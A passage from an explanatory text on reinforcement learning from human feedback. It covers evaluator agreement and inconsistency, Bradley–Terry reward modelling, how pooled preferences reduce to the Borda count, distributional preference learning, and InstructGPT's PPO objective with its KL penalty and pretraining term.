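The correction also makes different tasks easier to compare. In Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choices, guessing produces only 25% agreement. The table applies the same formula to their agreement rates and those of Stiennon and colleagues, as Kaufmann and colleagues report them.

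| Who agreed | Observed | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training evaluators, with one another | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out evaluators, with one another | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Stiennon's researchers, with one another | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon's researchers, with their evaluators | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ziegler's researchers, with one another | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
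| Ziegler's researchers, with their evaluators, on two tasks | 38% and 46% | 25% | 0.17 and 0.28 |

Ziegler's researchers agreed with one another about as well as Stiennon's did, despite the lower percentage, but they agreed much less with their paid evaluators. Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap by training evaluators carefully, giving them feedback and staying in contact with them. Their researchers then agreed with the evaluators at least as well as with one another.

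None of these figures shows why people disagree. Suppose that every comparison has one verdict that all evaluators would reach if they judged carefully, and that each evaluator reaches it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two evaluators agree if both reach it or both miss it:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.726

This gives a *q* of about 0.84, so each evaluator would make a mistake on roughly one comparison in six.

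Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of the evaluators belong to one lasting camp and 16% to another, and the two camps want opposite things in every comparison. Two evaluators picked at random agree when they come from the same camp, and the equation is the same. A third possibility is that everyone agrees on the 45% of comparisons that are easy and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses match, which again gives an agreement rate of about 73%.

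Evaluators' disagreements probably come from a mixture of errors, real differences of opinion and guesses, and the right remedy depends on the proportions. Suppose OpenAI had collected three verdicts on each comparison and kept the majority's. If the disagreements were independent errors, the share of correct labels would rise from 84% to about 93%. If they came from two camps with different opinions, the larger camp would decide about 93% of the labels, and the smaller camp's share would fall from 16% to about 7%. If the evaluators were guessing, the majority's verdict would also be a guess.

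High agreement wouldn't show that the verdicts were true either, since a whole team can share an error.

Kraus and Kroll, like Coyne, would treat disagreement as error where a question has one right answer and keep it where people draw on their own experience, although some of that variation will still come from carelessness. They place image classification in between, because guidelines can define the categories but some pictures are still ambiguous. Ranking by overall quality can involve all three kinds of judgement at once. Evaluators may also disagree about what the user wanted, since about 8% of the prompts in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model are labelled ambiguous.

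Asking the same person again can separate these possibilities. Someone from a group with stable preferences will repeat their judgement, while someone who guessed will often give a different one.

### Asking the same person twice

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers suspected that many ratings are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion but want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions.

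Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because a robustness check with the same similarity threshold included far more pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both identical prompts and identical answers, and a different answer may deserve a different score.

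The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct while answering. For example, someone scored a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

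These proportions describe contradictions that the researchers had already selected, so they don't measure the share of all feedback that consists of non-attitudes. Part of the variation may also come from the scale, since a person can easily forget what she meant by 50 last time. A comparison would not have required her to remember.

PluriHarms tested whether wording alone could change a rating, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. About 71% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other prompt in the pair. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so other evaluators may have seen a real difference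 between them.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects collective verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they compared the spread of the ratings with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings, and counted a relatively large spread as inconsistency. The more consistent half of people rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers report that when only a few people judged each prompt, removing the inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

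Their appendix describes a simulation with panels of five people, in which a score of 50 separated harmful from harmless. Panels of the more consistent people reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent people did so on 11.

The choice of evaluators therefore matters for many prompts, but it is less clear that the filter removes noise. Removing evaluators at random would also flip some close verdicts. Prompts within a theme can differ in severity, so an evaluator who distinguishes mild requests from grave ones will have a wide spread of scores and may count as inconsistent, while one who gives every prompt nearly 100 will look very consistent. The filter may partly favour strict evaluators over those who distinguish between prompts.

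Ghafouri and colleagues instead argue from this result that inconsistent evaluators make verdicts more permissive, so their errors won't simply average out. They also reject the idea that these evaluators were merely inattentive, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

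The 18.6% figure concerns ratings of how harmful prompts are, so we can't apply it to InstructGPT's rankings of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Stiennon and colleagues had earlier excluded low-confidence labels from the reward model's training data and generally gained nothing. This gives some reason to doubt that filtering would help, and suggests that imperfect labels can still be useful.

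### Difficulties in labelling, and remedies

Psychologists have long known that the way a question is asked can influence the preferences people report. Kaufmann and colleagues apply several of their findings to RLHF. Equivalent descriptions of the same options can lead to different choices. The order of the items also matters, because evaluators learn the task as they go, compare new items with earlier ones, and eventually get tired or bored. Evaluators who can see one another's verdicts may adjust their own to match, which would raise the agreement rate without making any verdict more accurate.

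People also give weight to qualities that are easy to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and colleagues in which evaluators favoured assertive answers over factual ones, since checking facts usually requires outside help. If all evaluators share this tendency, it won't show up as disagreement.

Kraus and Kroll recommend some simple remedies: a small pilot study, practice rounds in which researchers can answer questions, clear instructions, and short tasks that don't tire people. The pilot can show whether clearer instructions resolve a disagreement or whether it comes from personal judgement.

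However, instructions can be too strict. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to get high agreement on how violent television programmes were. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. The labels were consistent but no longer measured what the public means by violence.

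Another remedy, which Coyne also proposes, is to split the question into parts. Glaese and colleagues, whose work Kaufmann and colleagues describe, gave evaluators several written rules and collected a preference for each one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate judgements of qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An evaluator could then record that the blanket answer is false and charming instead of combining both opinions in one rank. For greetings and other routine exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

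Developers can also repeat questions during evaluators' ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing evaluators 5 to 8% of their items again, with at least twenty other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. More expensive checks vary the wording, or have the same people judge at least a fifth of the items again after a week or two.

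These checks find people who contradict themselves, but they miss errors that people make consistently. An evaluator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will pass, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing evaluators to discover such definitions. An evaluator who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases will also pass, but checking the answers against established facts would reveal the mistake.

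## Fitting one reward model to many evaluators

During reinforcement learning, a language model produces hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than a team of evaluators could read, so the reward model scores them instead. It uses the evaluators' rankings of other answers to estimate what they would think of answers they have never seen.

### From a language model to a score

A language model converts text, layer by layer, into a long list of numbers. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the model trained on the evaluators' demonstrations and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer, and the number it outputs is the answer's score.

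All the InstructGPT models learned from the same reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but training one was less stable, and using it would have made reinforcement learning require much more computation.

An appendix to the paper gives a slightly different account, in which the final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on nine public datasets, mostly tests of question answering and reasoning. They kept this starting point mainly for historical reasons, and got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on demonstrations.

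The training data consisted of rankings for 33,207 prompts, 26,584 written by customers and 6,623 by evaluators. For each answer, the network receives only the prompt and the answer's text, with no information about who ranked the answer, how sure she was or whether she looked anything up. An evaluator's beliefs can therefore affect the score only through how she ranked the answers.

### The Bradley–Terry assumption and the loss

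Comparisons contain no scores, so the researchers need an assumption that connects the two. InstructGPT relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *σ*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Gaps add up, so if A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

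Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the evaluators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Training looks for the parameters that make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a quantity called the loss:

loss(*θ*) = −(1 / (*K* choose 2)) · E[ log *σ*( *r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*) ) ]

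| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The reward model's parameters, which determine every score |
| *x* | A prompt |
| *w*, *l* | The output that the evaluator preferred, and the one that she ranked lower |
| *r*(*x*, *w*) | The reward model's score for output *w* as an answer to prompt *x* |
| *σ* | The logistic function defined above, which turns a gap into a probability |
| log | The natural logarithm |
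| E | The average over the dataset of comparisons |
| *K* | The number of outputs in a ranking, from four to nine |
| *K* choose 2 | The number of pairs among them, *K*(*K* − 1)/2 |

Suppose an evaluator ranks the blanket answer about the Moon above the accurate one about the phase angle. The reward model currently scores the blanket answer at 0.5 and the accurate one at 1.3. The preferred answer's score minus the other's is −0.8, so the model assigns her choice a probability of *σ*(−0.8), about 0.31. The loss for this pair is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. If she had preferred the accurate answer, the loss would have been −log 0.69, or about 0.37.

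Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, which tends to raise the blanket answer's score and lower the other one. The strength of this push equals 1 minus the probability the model gave to her choice. It is 0.69 here, but would have been 0.31 if she had chosen the other answer, as the model predicted. An unexpected verdict therefore has more influence than an expected one, whether the evaluator noticed something others missed or made a mistake.

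### Why comparisons from one prompt stay together

A network usually processes a batch of examples each time before adjusting its parameters. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together and drew batches from the mixture, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't help it predict new choices.

The reward model overfitted because it was trained on the same outputs repeatedly. In a ranking of nine outputs, each output appears in eight comparisons. If these comparisons are scattered over different batches, training updates the model on the same output eight times in a single pass through the data. The model also overfitted quickly whenever the researchers made more than one pass.

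They therefore treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single element of a batch. They scored each of the nine outputs once, computed the loss for all 36 pairs from those scores, and adjusted the network once for the whole batch. This saved a lot of computation and made the reward model more accurate on new comparisons. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so one pass through the data took about 520 adjustments.

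Dividing by the number of pairs also affects how much each evaluator's ranking counts. The natural reading of the formula is that training averages the loss within each prompt and then across prompts, although taken literally it divides by the number of pairs after already averaging. On the natural reading, a ranking of nine outputs has the same weight as a ranking of four. If an evaluator wrongly places an output first, that output wins three of the six comparisons in a ranking of four, which is half of that prompt's weight, but eight of 36, or about 22%, in a ranking of nine.

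### General models of human feedback

Bradley–Terry is a special case of a broader account in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, who describe almost all feedback as a choice from a set of options. An evaluator comparing two answers has two options, and an evaluator ranking four answers has 24, one for each possible order. Each option *c* has a utility *u*(*c*), a number for how good it is, which the evaluator perceives with a random error *ε*(*c*). She picks the option with the highest *u*(*c*) + *ε*(*c*).

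The predictions depend on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^*u*(*c*). This is the Boltzmann model, and with two options it becomes Bradley–Terry. Normally distributed errors give an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Researchers often choose the Boltzmann model because its formula is easy to work with. Under this model, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer, but people's choices don't always follow this rule.

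People also differ in how reliably they pick the better option. A rationality coefficient *ρ* represents this by multiplying the utilities, so that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(*ρu*(*c*)). At *ρ* = 0 an evaluator chooses at random, and as *ρ* grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If the utilities of two answers differ by 0.85, an evaluator with *ρ* = 1 picks the better one 70% of the time, compared with 60% for *ρ* = 0.5 and about 85% for *ρ* = 2.

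Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments by Ghosal and colleagues in which estimating this coefficient improved reward learning. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let the coefficient vary with both the evaluator and the question. An astronomer could then have a high value for questions about the Moon and a low one for questions about contract law.

These coefficients are hard to estimate because they appear only multiplied by the utilities. A 70% majority fits a utility gap of 0.85 with *ρ* = 1 and a gap of 0.42 with *ρ* = 2 equally well. Researchers can tell the coefficients and the utilities apart only if they already know the rewards for some calibration items.

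Christiano and colleagues used a simpler correction in their 2017 work on games and robots. They assumed that a person follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise, so the predicted probability of a choice stays between 5% and 95%. The most unexpected labels affect the scores most under plain Bradley–Terry, but this correction gives a very unexpected label little effect because it was probably a mistake.

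All these models allow for evaluators' errors, but evaluators may also want different things. Researchers can give each evaluator a separate utility function or assume several groups with different functions, but they more often fit one function to everyone.

InstructGPT's loss has none of these refinements. It fixes the rationality coefficient at 1 for every evaluator and every question, does not account separately for slips, and assumes the whole team shares one set of scores. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the difference between two scores as the log-odds that "a human labeler" will prefer one response, but the model does not represent which labeler that is.

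Ignoring differences in reliability does limited harm if the unreliable evaluators guess at random. Suppose half the evaluators are careful and prefer A to B 70% of the time, while the other half choose at random. A's overall share of the preferences falls to 60%, and the gap between the two fitted scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41, but A stays ahead. Mistakes that many evaluators share are more serious, because they can reverse the order.

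### What pooling does

Pooling means training one reward model on all the evaluators' comparisons without recording who made which. Suppose that 70% of evaluators prefer the accurate answer about the Moon, A, to the blanket answer, B. If the reward model can set the gap *d* between these two scores freely, the average loss is

−0.7 log *σ*(*d*) − 0.3 log *σ*(−*d*)

Its slope is *σ*(*d*) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where *σ*(*d*) = 0.7. The fitted gap is therefore ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

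The calculation uses only the proportion of votes, so the gap is 0.85 whether the 30% who chose B are wrong about the astronomy or put simplicity first. It is also 0.85 if every evaluator chooses B three times out of ten. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but would not distinguish between these cases.

The reward model also cannot remove the disagreement by fitting the data better. Even at the best gap between the two scores, the loss is about 0.61, compared with 0.69 when the scores are equal.

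Most of InstructGPT's prompts were each ranked by only one contractor, so a vote of 70 to 30 on the same pair of answers would rarely appear in its data. Disagreement would appear across similar prompts instead. For instance, one evaluator might prefer a simple falsehood about the Moon, while another prefers a technical truth about the tides. The network has to predict both choices with the same parameters, so it tends towards an average for answers of that kind. Which prompts count as similar depends on what the network has learned.

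### How the majority's favourite can lose

With three answers, pooling can do more than shrink a gap. Let C be the false and rude answer, which talks about "progressive occultation" and adds that the daughter should know this by now. Three evaluators know the astronomy, so they rank the accurate answer (A) first, the gentle but false answer (B) second, and C last. Two others believe the Earth's shadow explanation, so they think only A is false and rank the answers B, C, A.

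If every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. (C's score is set to 0, since only gaps matter.)

| Pair | Evaluators who prefer the first | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 of 5 (60%) | 42% |
| A or C | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |
| B or C | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |

The accurate answer wins both of its head-to-head votes by three to two, but the blanket answer gets the highest score, even though most of the evaluators knew it was false.

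No set of scores on a single scale could reproduce these votes. If A scored above B, A would have to beat C by a wider margin than B does, but B beats C unanimously and A beats C by only three to two. The scores with the lowest loss only approximate the votes, and they rank B first.

The same five rankings, and therefore the same scores, could also come from people who agree about the astronomy. Two of them might dislike technical language in an answer for a child so much that they would prefer even the rude answer.

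The result also depends on C, although nobody prefers it to B. If the evaluators had compared only A and B, A's fitted reward would have been higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The order B, A, C is the result of a voting method called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her last. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines the Borda score by such points and proves that Bradley–Terry rewards rank the alternatives in the same order.

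Equivalently, an answer's Borda count is the share of evaluators who prefer it in a head-to-head vote, averaged over the alternatives. For B this is the average of 40% and 100%, or 70%. For A it is 60%, and for C it is 20%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the evaluator's identity, the day of the week, a passing lapse of attention, and the criterion the evaluator had in mind. Preference learning from pooled human feedback still has to give each answer one score, and they proved that it combines the hidden contexts by Borda count.

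The proof starts from the condition for the lowest loss. At that point, a small change in any one answer's score brings no further improvement, which requires that

sum over the other answers *c* of *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(*c*)) = sum over the other answers *c* of P(A preferred to *c*)

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for A, and the right side is the number that A actually received. The same equation holds for every other answer. In the Moon example, the fitted scores give A a 42% chance against B and 78% against C, while A's real share was 60% in both contests. Both pairs add up to 1.2, so the fit gets A's total right even though it gets each contest wrong.

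The last step is to show that an answer's predicted total rises with its score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of this argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They place an answer at score *t* and compute its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Raising *t* improves the answer's chance against every opponent, so the average rises too. If two answers have different Borda counts, the one with the higher count must therefore have the higher score.

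Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's. The early authors assumed that some set of Bradley–Terry scores had generated the comparisons. The result matters more for RLHF when that assumption is false, as it is for the five rankings of the Moon answers.

### What the Borda count rewards

Voting theorists call a candidate that wins every head-to-head vote a Condorcet winner. A is a Condorcet winner but loses under the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that standard RLHF objectives inherit from the Borda count.

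It isn't always a defect. B is the first or second choice of all five evaluators, while A is the last choice of two, so B might well be the fairer compromise if the question were what tone to take with children. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. But wide acceptability is a poor reason to prefer a false answer to a true one.

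The Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose the information has a utility of −1 for the 80% of students who find it a nuisance and 20 for the rest, who benefit from it. Its average utility is 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the reward model gives a lower score to answers that include it than to answers that leave it out.

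Ouyang and colleagues describe their method as aligning the model to the average labeler's preference. Under the Borda result, this is an average of positions in a ranking, which can differ from the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by either average gives the same order if evaluators' deviations from the average are independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. In general the two orders differ, and no method can always recover the order of average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

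Evaluators can also exploit the Borda count by ranking insincerely. If the three who prefer A pretended to prefer the rude answer to the blanket one, B would drop to 4 points and A would win with 6. InstructGPT's evaluators had little opportunity to do this, since they mostly judged different prompts and were paid to follow instructions. Insincere ranking would be a greater concern if evaluators represented groups with a stake in the model's behaviour.

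### When the result holds

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes an idealised case with unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can score each answer independently of the others. It also allows for a small penalty on large scores. If there were only two answers and every evaluator preferred the same one, fitting the model without this penalty would push their scores apart indefinitely.

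The choice of pairs to compare can change how the reward model ranks the responses. In the Moon example, A would overtake B if evaluators compared those two more than twice as often as either of the other pairs. InstructGPT's rankings cover the pairs almost equally because each ranking includes every pair once, though dropping the ties makes the coverage less even.

Duplicates can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often expresses the same answer in several ways, and that the number of versions depends largely on chance in sampling. If the five evaluators had seen four near-identical versions of A alongside B and C, and had been indifferent among the versions, A would have finished above B even though no one's preferences had changed. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but this requires choosing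 how to measure closeness.

The assumption of independent scores is the least realistic, because a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. Shared parameters let it score new answers, but they can also break guarantees that hold in the ideal case. With independent scores, an answer that every evaluator prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extended the proof to richer models.

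An extreme case would be a reward model that could detect only the length of an answer. If the shorter answer won most comparisons, the model would give short answers higher scores, even for a pair in which everyone preferred the longer one. A network with 6 billion parameters can detect far more than length. The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in systems like InstructGPT.

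Developers can also change the voting rule before training begins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many keep only the majority's choice in each comparison. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the accurate answer comes first. But a majority of 51% counts as much as a unanimous vote. InstructGPT also could not have used this rule for most of its comparisons, because each had only one verdict.

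### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context without recording it. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is meant to represent differences between contexts, such as evaluators' differing opinions, so it need not narrow with more data.

In one version, the network outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *s* for each answer. The probability that A beats B is then

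P(A preferred to B) = *Φ*( (*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*s*(A)² + *s*(B)²) )

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same part as *σ* in Bradley–Terry. Training again minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice. A second version drops the bell curve and estimates a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The extra number lets the model describe votes that a single scale can't. For example, B could have a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, while A has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 5. The formula then predicts that A beats B 56% of the time and C 64% of the time, and that B beats C 99% of the time. The real votes were 60%, 60% and 100%, so this fit is much closer than the single-score one. A's large standard deviation shows that it is the answer people disagree about.

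The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which evaluators had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input showing which criterion an evaluator used. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. A lower *r*² indicates more hidden context.

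| Training data | *r*², mean and spread | *r*², evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since *r*² was lowest for the combined data. The values are only useful for comparisons within one version, because *r*² was 0.53 for the mixture in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second.

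Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. They had one safe and one harmful response to each of these prompts. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. The version with evenly spaced scores did so in 32% of cases when they used its average score for each response, but in only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of each response's range. With either method, it predicted which response to a harmless prompt evaluators found more helpful with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

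Judging answers by the bottom of the range penalises any answer that people disagree about. This works well when they disagree because a response would help a burglar and harm everyone else. But the same rule would rank the accurate answer last in the Moon figures, below the false and rude one, because two of the five evaluators were wrong about the Moon.

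## Training the model on the reward and testing the result

With the reward model ready, OpenAI could begin reinforcement learning. The evaluators' main task from then on was to judge the trained models.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, because it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. InstructGPT's policy started as a version of GPT-3 trained on the evaluators' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues then trained it in rounds on about 31,000 prompts from customers. In each round the policy generated 512 answers, picking each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. The reward model scored the complete answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters. The policy generated 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, or about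 eight for each prompt.

PPO compares each score with a prediction from another network, the value function, which predicts the score as the policy writes. In InstructGPT, the value function began as a copy of the reward model. Suppose it predicts 0.4 for the parent's question about the Moon, and the policy gives the blanket answer, which scores 1.0. The answer scored 0.6 more than predicted, so PPO makes its tokens more probable. An answer that scored 0.1 would become less probable.

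The adjustments to the policy have to be small because an earlier version of it wrote the scored answers. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability when the answer was written. Under InstructGPT's setting, raising a token in a good answer above 1.2 times its old probability, or lowering a token in a bad answer below 0.8 times, does not improve the training objective any further in that round.

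Kaufmann and colleagues explain that researchers can treat a whole answer as a single action because it gets only one score. This is like a "bandit" problem, where an agent makes one choice, receives a reward and starts again. The score does not show which words were responsible for it. If an explanation of the Moon's phases contains three true sentences and a false one, and still scores higher than expected, training tends to make all four more likely. The survey also describes work by Chan and colleagues, who try to divide the score among the tokens using the weights that the reward model's last layer places on them.

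### The full objective

InstructGPT's training looks for the parameters that make this quantity as large as possible:

objective(*φ*) = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) ) ] + *γ* E[ log *π*(*z*) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *φ* | The policy's parameters |
| *x*, *y* | A customer's prompt, and the answer that the policy gives |
| *r*(*x*, *y*) | The reward model's score for that answer |
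| *π*(*y* \| *x*) | The probability that the policy gives answer *y* to prompt *x* |
| *π*₀(*y* \| *x*) | The same probability under the model that the policy started from |
| *β* | The weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, 0.02 for InstructGPT |
| *z* | A piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data |
| *γ* | The weight of the pretraining term, 27.8 for InstructGPT |
| E | An average, over prompts and answers in one case and over pretraining text in the other |

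The deduction weighted by *β* is the KL penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the policy becomes 100 times as likely as the starting model to give the blanket answer, the deduction for that answer is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09.

The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which the policy learns to produce answers that score highly but that people would not like. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's evaluators ranked came from models trained only on demonstrations. When the policy writes something that such a model would almost never produce, the reward model has been trained on few similar answers, so its score may be badly wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the results of training with different values of *β*. Ratings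 were best at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both without a penalty and at *β* = 2.

Early versions of the policy did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They corrected most of it by adding the pretraining term, which continues to train the policy to predict ordinary text. They used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the policy wrote. The table gives scores out of 100 for the models with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included some worked examples.

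| Test | GPT-3 | Without the pretraining term | With the pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The recovery was less complete when the prompts had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the policy without the term scored 13.1, and the policy with it scored 15.2.

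A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised *β* on the smallest model to as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value, the policy still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, and its reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned.

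### How training amplifies a majority

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, the score minus the penalty must come to the same number for every possible answer to a prompt. Otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from answers with a lower total to answers with a higher one. Solving for the probabilities gives a formula that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

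*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* ) / *Z*(*x*)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/*β*), then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose again that 70% of evaluators prefer the accurate answer about the Moon to the blanket answer, so the fitted gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose also that these are the only two possible answers, and that the starting model gives each half the time. Under the best policy, the odds of the accurate answer are (0.7/0.3)^(1/*β*), or about e^(0.85/*β*).

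| *β* | Odds of the accurate answer | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 0.02 | about 2.5 billion billion to 1 | practically 100% |

The policy reproduces the vote at *β* = 1, but at *β* = 0.1 it gives the blanket answer only about once in 4,800 replies, so a divided panel yields nearly uniform output. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for two answers and reports that developers typically choose a *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, the answer preferred by 80% makes up 99.9999% of the outputs at *β* = 0.1.

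The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the blanket answer 99% of the time, the best policy at *β* = 1 would still give it about 98% of the time, although 70% of evaluators prefer the alternative. At *β* = 0.1, the best policy would give the alternative about 48 times as often as the blanket answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model favours one answer so strongly that the evaluators' preferences have almost no influence, and reports such "preference collapse" in experiments with two language models.

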